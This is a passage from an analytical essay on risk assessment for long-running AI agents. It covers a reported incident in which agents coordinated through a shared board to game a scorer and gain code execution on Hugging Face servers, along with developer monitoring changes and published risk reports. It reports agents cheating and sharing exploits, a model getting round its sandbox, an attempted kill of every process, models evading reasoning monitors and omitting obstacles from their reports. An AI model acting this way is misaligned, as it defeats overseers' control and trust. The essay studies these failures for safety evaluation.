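The Hugging Face attack took about 65 hours to develop, from the start of the main message board to when an agent first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had stopped all the agents and erased the board after a day, the agents would by then have had plans for fooling the scorer and a way to produce flags, but no Hugging Face credentials.

But no single agent had to work for all 65 hours. The agent that started the board passed its notes to one with a larger budget, and OpenAI launched further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July. New agents could read what the others had learned and join in at once. Wijk and colleagues believe that together the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. However, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during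 the period studied, and it is unclear how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

Agents recruited others that were close to the end of their budgets for experiments that could wreck the recruits' chances of passing, because those agents had little left to lose. In one type of experiment, an agent tried to bring down the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether the system would replace the program with an easier version that the agents had prepared. If this failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the others would learn from the attempt.

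The ExploitGym incident is some evidence against Mallen's argument that long-term goals are the most likely to spread. The agents mostly had a short-term goal, to pass a test, yet they shared discoveries freely, and some gave up their own chances in order to help others. An AI labeled 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and found that 21 mentioned helping other agents, though the investigators didn't check the labels in detail. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which may explain this behavior. If so, agents can pass on misaligned work out of a habit of helping, without any long-term goal.

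Many agents on the board were trying to cheat before they found it, so its growth shouldn't be read as one misaligned agent corrupting 1,200 others. This also makes R, the earlier measure of spread between episodes, hard to estimate. R would be easier to estimate for the attack, since most participants joined only after reading about it. But one message could reach hundreds of agents at once, and many of them then posted their own, so the investigators' figures don't show how many others each agent recruited.

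A limit on each agent's running time would therefore have had less effect than one might expect from the 65-hour figure. If OpenAI had stopped every agent after 24 hours but left the board in place, the agents launched on 10 and 11 July could still have read their predecessors' notes and carried on.

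## How developers and evaluators assess risk over long episodes

Before an operator leaves an agent running for days, someone has to judge how likely it is to become misaligned during the run. Thousands of short tests can give good evidence about an agent's first hour of work but almost none about its twentieth. OpenAI changed its tests and monitoring after running into this problem. Anthropic has relied partly on the argument that its model couldn't keep a harmful plan going unnoticed long enough for it to succeed.

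### What a clean test result shows

If misaligned states begin at a constant rate of m per hour, as in the two-state model, the chance of seeing none in N independent hours of testing is e^(−mN). This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/N, so a developer who sees none can take about 3/N as the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate.

For 10,000 one-hour tests, the limit is 0.0003 per hour, or one misaligned state in about 3,300 hours of work. At that rate, a three-day job would have a 2% chance of including one, and the 30,000 agents running at once on Anthropic's internal platform would produce about 1,500 misaligned states a week.

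Even that limit assumes the rate stays constant, and each of the 10,000 tests lasted only an hour. Suppose nothing goes wrong in the first ten hours, but misaligned states then begin at a rate of 0.01 per hour. The agent would pass every test and still have a 46% chance of becoming misaligned during a three-day job. The rate could plausibly rise because agents can lose rules when their context is compacted and may not reach the hardest part of a job until the second day. It could also fall if most triggers are in the opening request, and one-hour tests can't show which will happen.

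Full-length tests avoid the assumption that problems arise at a constant hourly rate, and they use no more agent-hours than short tests. If 100 three-day runs show no problems, the chance that such a job goes wrong is at most about 3%, whenever the problem would have started. Running 7,200 one-hour tests with no problems takes the same number of agent-hours and gives the same 3%, but only if the assumption holds. At the $22.50 per agent-hour of Anthropic's research demonstration, either set would cost about $162,000. The main drawback of the long tests is that they take three days.

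Tests are also rarely independent. A developer might run 50 scenarios 200 times each and count 10,000 tests. METR's agents usually got the same result each time they repeated a task, and if misalignment works the same way, the developer has closer to 50 independent observations. Even if no test found misalignment, the agent could still go wrong in up to 6% of scenarios.

Short tests provide even less information about recovery. With m at the limit of 0.0003, the expected misaligned time in a 100-hour episode is 3.5 minutes if misaligned states last two hours on average, and 1.5 hours if they never end. The same 10,000 clean tests are consistent with both cases.

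### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's existing tests missed its long-running model's misbehaviour, which included spending an hour getting round its sandbox. The company concluded from these failures that evaluations should match real deployment in both the kind of work and its length. While internal access was paused, it built new adversarial tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

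A test built from an incident is useful because the situation really occurred. But it covers only failures that somebody has already noticed, and a developer who trains a model until it passes such tests may fix those cases without fixing similar ones. Holding back some incidents for a final test would help show whether the improvement carries over.

OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and says it then stayed aligned for longer. Forgetting instructions is one reason the rate of misalignment might rise over time. The training wouldn't have helped much with the ExploitGym agents, which remembered their rules and broke them anyway.

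Third, OpenAI changed its monitoring. Many safety controls check one action at a time and either block it or ask the user to approve it. OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its new monitor reviews the whole run so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done in long sessions.

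In the two-state model, a pause works like an outside source of recovery. It can end a misaligned state that the agent would never have left by itself, provided the user recognises the problem and doesn't just click to continue.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of internal sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

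These results are self-reported, and OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it replayed, what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards caught, or how often they stopped harmless work. A small set of cases can't establish much about rare failures. Even if a monitor caught all of 20 independent cases, it might still miss up to 14% of similar cases. The replays also weren't exact, because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly and the model didn't always try the same thing again.

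The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, all of the model's commands had hung, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and never ran, so it did no harm, but on a machine that was responding normally it could have destroyed other work. The model's attempted actions matter more than their outcomes for predicting the next long episode.

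OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt users less often, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. The replay results may not hold for the tuned version. No serious incidents have been found since access resumed, but that count relies partly on the monitor's own detections, so it would miss any failure that neither the monitor nor a user noticed.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

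Anthropic's April risk report assesses more broadly whether the model could do something that greatly raises the risk of a later catastrophe. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating doesn't cover most of what could go wrong in a three-day codebase migration.

Anthropic treats coherent and context-dependent misalignment as two ends of a spectrum, measured roughly by the fraction of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned processing in a model. The company considers the coherent end more dangerous, partly because a model that is misaligned in most contexts will also be misaligned when the best opportunities arise, and can take small steps in one context that help it in another. Context-dependent misalignment could accumulate in the same way only if the misaligned agent gained significant control over later inputs, or if the same triggers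 kept appearing in many similar contexts.

Both exceptions are more likely in a long episode. An agent writes much of its own later input through its actions, notes and summaries, and an impossible task stays in the context for as long as the agent works on it.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audit is better at finding coherent misalignment than misalignment with a narrow trigger, because a model with a narrow trigger may be "genuinely aligned" on nearly every input the auditors try. For narrow triggers, it relies more on monitoring and internal trial use. Trial use can include real long jobs, so it is the more relevant evidence for long episodes.

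*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, highlights a new 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before wider internal use of the model as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, a team ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The short window may not be the reason, since real use is also more varied than any test. But a 24-hour review can't detect behaviour that appears only after an agent has run for more than a day.

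Anthropic relies on several limits on harm that would take days. One is that somebody would probably notice if a large piece of text carrying a plan or a trigger reached hundreds of copies over a few days. Anthropic says this limits the risk from slow attacks and repairable damage, so it offers less protection against quick, irreversible acts.

Another limit is the model's competence at secrecy and long-term planning. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could act "coherently and covertly over periods spanning multiple months", and adds that a long-running agent would also face any safeguards the company introduced in the meantime. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden second task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time in runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. When prompted to act only when confident,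 it attempted just one of the tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. A similar prompt made it less successful on a second test, so Anthropic concluded that it couldn't reliably pick good opportunities.

This is reasonable evidence against a secret plan lasting months. It is weaker evidence against one lasting a few days, and it doesn't show how often the model would openly depart from its instructions. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past technical obstacles. It considered it unlikely that the model would try to copy itself outside the company, but thought the most likely cause would be an extreme workaround of this kind, perhaps during "a difficult long-running task".

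A few of the limits also depend directly on episode length. For example, Anthropic argues that an isolated case of misalignment wouldn't corrupt a future model's training data, because the model couldn't produce enough data in a single transcript. That argument gets weaker as transcripts get longer.

The same is true of Anthropic's per-response rates. The company's monitoring found dishonesty about these workarounds, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's completions. An agent that produced a completion every 26 seconds would produce about 10,000 in three days, so at that rate the chance of at least one such case would be up to 2%. The figure for a hard three-day job could be higher, because the average includes many short, easy tasks that present no obstacles.

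### Mallen's criticism

In Redwood Research's post on deployment-time spread, Mallen calls Anthropic's analysis of how misalignment might spread "largely good" and mostly agrees with its conclusion for this model. But he objects that Anthropic doesn't use the analysis, or even refer to it, in the sections that assess overall risk. There, Anthropic implicitly treats the model's motivations at the start of a deployment as representative of its motivations throughout.

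Mallen proposes that Anthropic add the spread of misalignment between running copies to its list of routes to serious harm, and that it discuss in its overall alignment assessment whether the model's motivations stay stable. The closest route already on the list is a copy that keeps running inside the company without the usual safeguards, but Mallen points out that misalignment can spread in other ways. He also finds Anthropic's reasons for not worrying about that route weak as argued. Anthropic itself rated three of its four mitigating factors for it as weak.

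Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but its report contains a partial answer. Under its definition, a model that would start misbehaving after 20 hours in a particular context already has context-dependent misalignment, even if it behaves perfectly for the first 19. The overall assessment considers whether the model has undiscovered tendencies of this kind. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule them out, but thinks the risk is small, mainly because of its trial use of the model. It expects the remaining risk to come from changes in how employees use the model, such as heavy use of a new harness.

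I think this answers part of the criticism, because Anthropic didn't simply assume that good behaviour at the start would continue. But the argument then depends on whether the trial use included enough long episodes, and moving to much longer ones is the kind of change in use that Anthropic says could expose new behaviour. The argument also doesn't address misalignment that builds up over weeks in shared files or memory, which a short trial would miss however closely people watched it.

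A developer might also argue that because earlier models never spread misalignment during deployment, a slightly better one probably won't either. Mallen considers this somewhat reasonable if the earlier deployments resembled the next one. But he worries that better planning, reliability and stealth would make such spread possible, so a clean record with weaker models becomes less informative with each release.

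Other companies had done less when Mallen wrote. He found no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk for Google's Gemini 3.1 or xAI's Grok 4.1. OpenAI gave more of the relevant evidence for GPT-5.5, especially about monitoring. Meta went further for Muse Spark by combining its evidence into an overall judgement, but didn't mention the spread of misalignment during deployment.

Another Redwood Research post, about whether Anthropic's tests would have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview, says current assessments are not critical, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

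### Later models

Google's safety reporting has expanded considerably since Gemini 3.1. *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October 2026 safety report, assesses overall loss-of-control risk, with a section on key assumptions, and separately assesses alignment, covering cheating and overreach. The assumptions section is the natural place to state whether the argument depends on the model's motivations staying the same throughout a deployment, and over how many hours anyone has checked that they do.

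*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on that report, says Google can't rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which it might undermine human oversight. The commentary also notes that the model can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it perform worse on hard tasks. If that penalty persists, it should make long covert plans harder than short ones, since a long plan usually involves more difficult steps.

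OpenAI's results also offer some support for Mallen's prediction that developers would soon be unable to rely on their models' incompetence at stealth. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. These results don't measure whether a model can keep up a plan for days.

OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones. This is less reassuring if the new models work for longer. For example, if the tests last eight hours and users leave a new model running for three days instead of one, the tests cover a smaller share of what it does. The GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. On a long job, this could hide the most useful warning sign, because the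 agents in the July incidents went wrong after running into obstacles.

Both commentaries report that the newer models show more signs of recognising tests. The 3/N limit applies only to the conditions tested, which may include the model thinking it is being tested. More tests of the same kind lower the limit but don't make it more relevant to real use.

Anthropic again rated alignment risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, correcting a summary that had originally said "low". A month after that correction, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking tests. The rating can still be right if, like the one in April, it covers only the risk of contributing to a catastrophe. But a "very low" rating isn't enough for an operator to conclude that an agent will stay within its limits for three days.

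### Testing the later hours directly

Evaluators can start some tests partway through an episode. UK AISI's continuation tests, for example, reach a late stage with little compute, but they rely on a history that another model generated.

A developer could instead use histories from real jobs. Suppose it saved the full state of 50 ordinary jobs at hour 20, then restarted each one 20 times in a sealed copy of its environment and watched for an hour. This would give 1,000 agent-hours of evidence about the twenty-first hour for about $22,500, and the model would be continuing its own work. But if misalignment depends on what happened earlier in the job, the sample is only 50 histories, and finding no misalignment would still be consistent with a problem in up to 6% of such histories. The copies would also have to match the original environments closely, which OpenAI's replays suggest is difficult.
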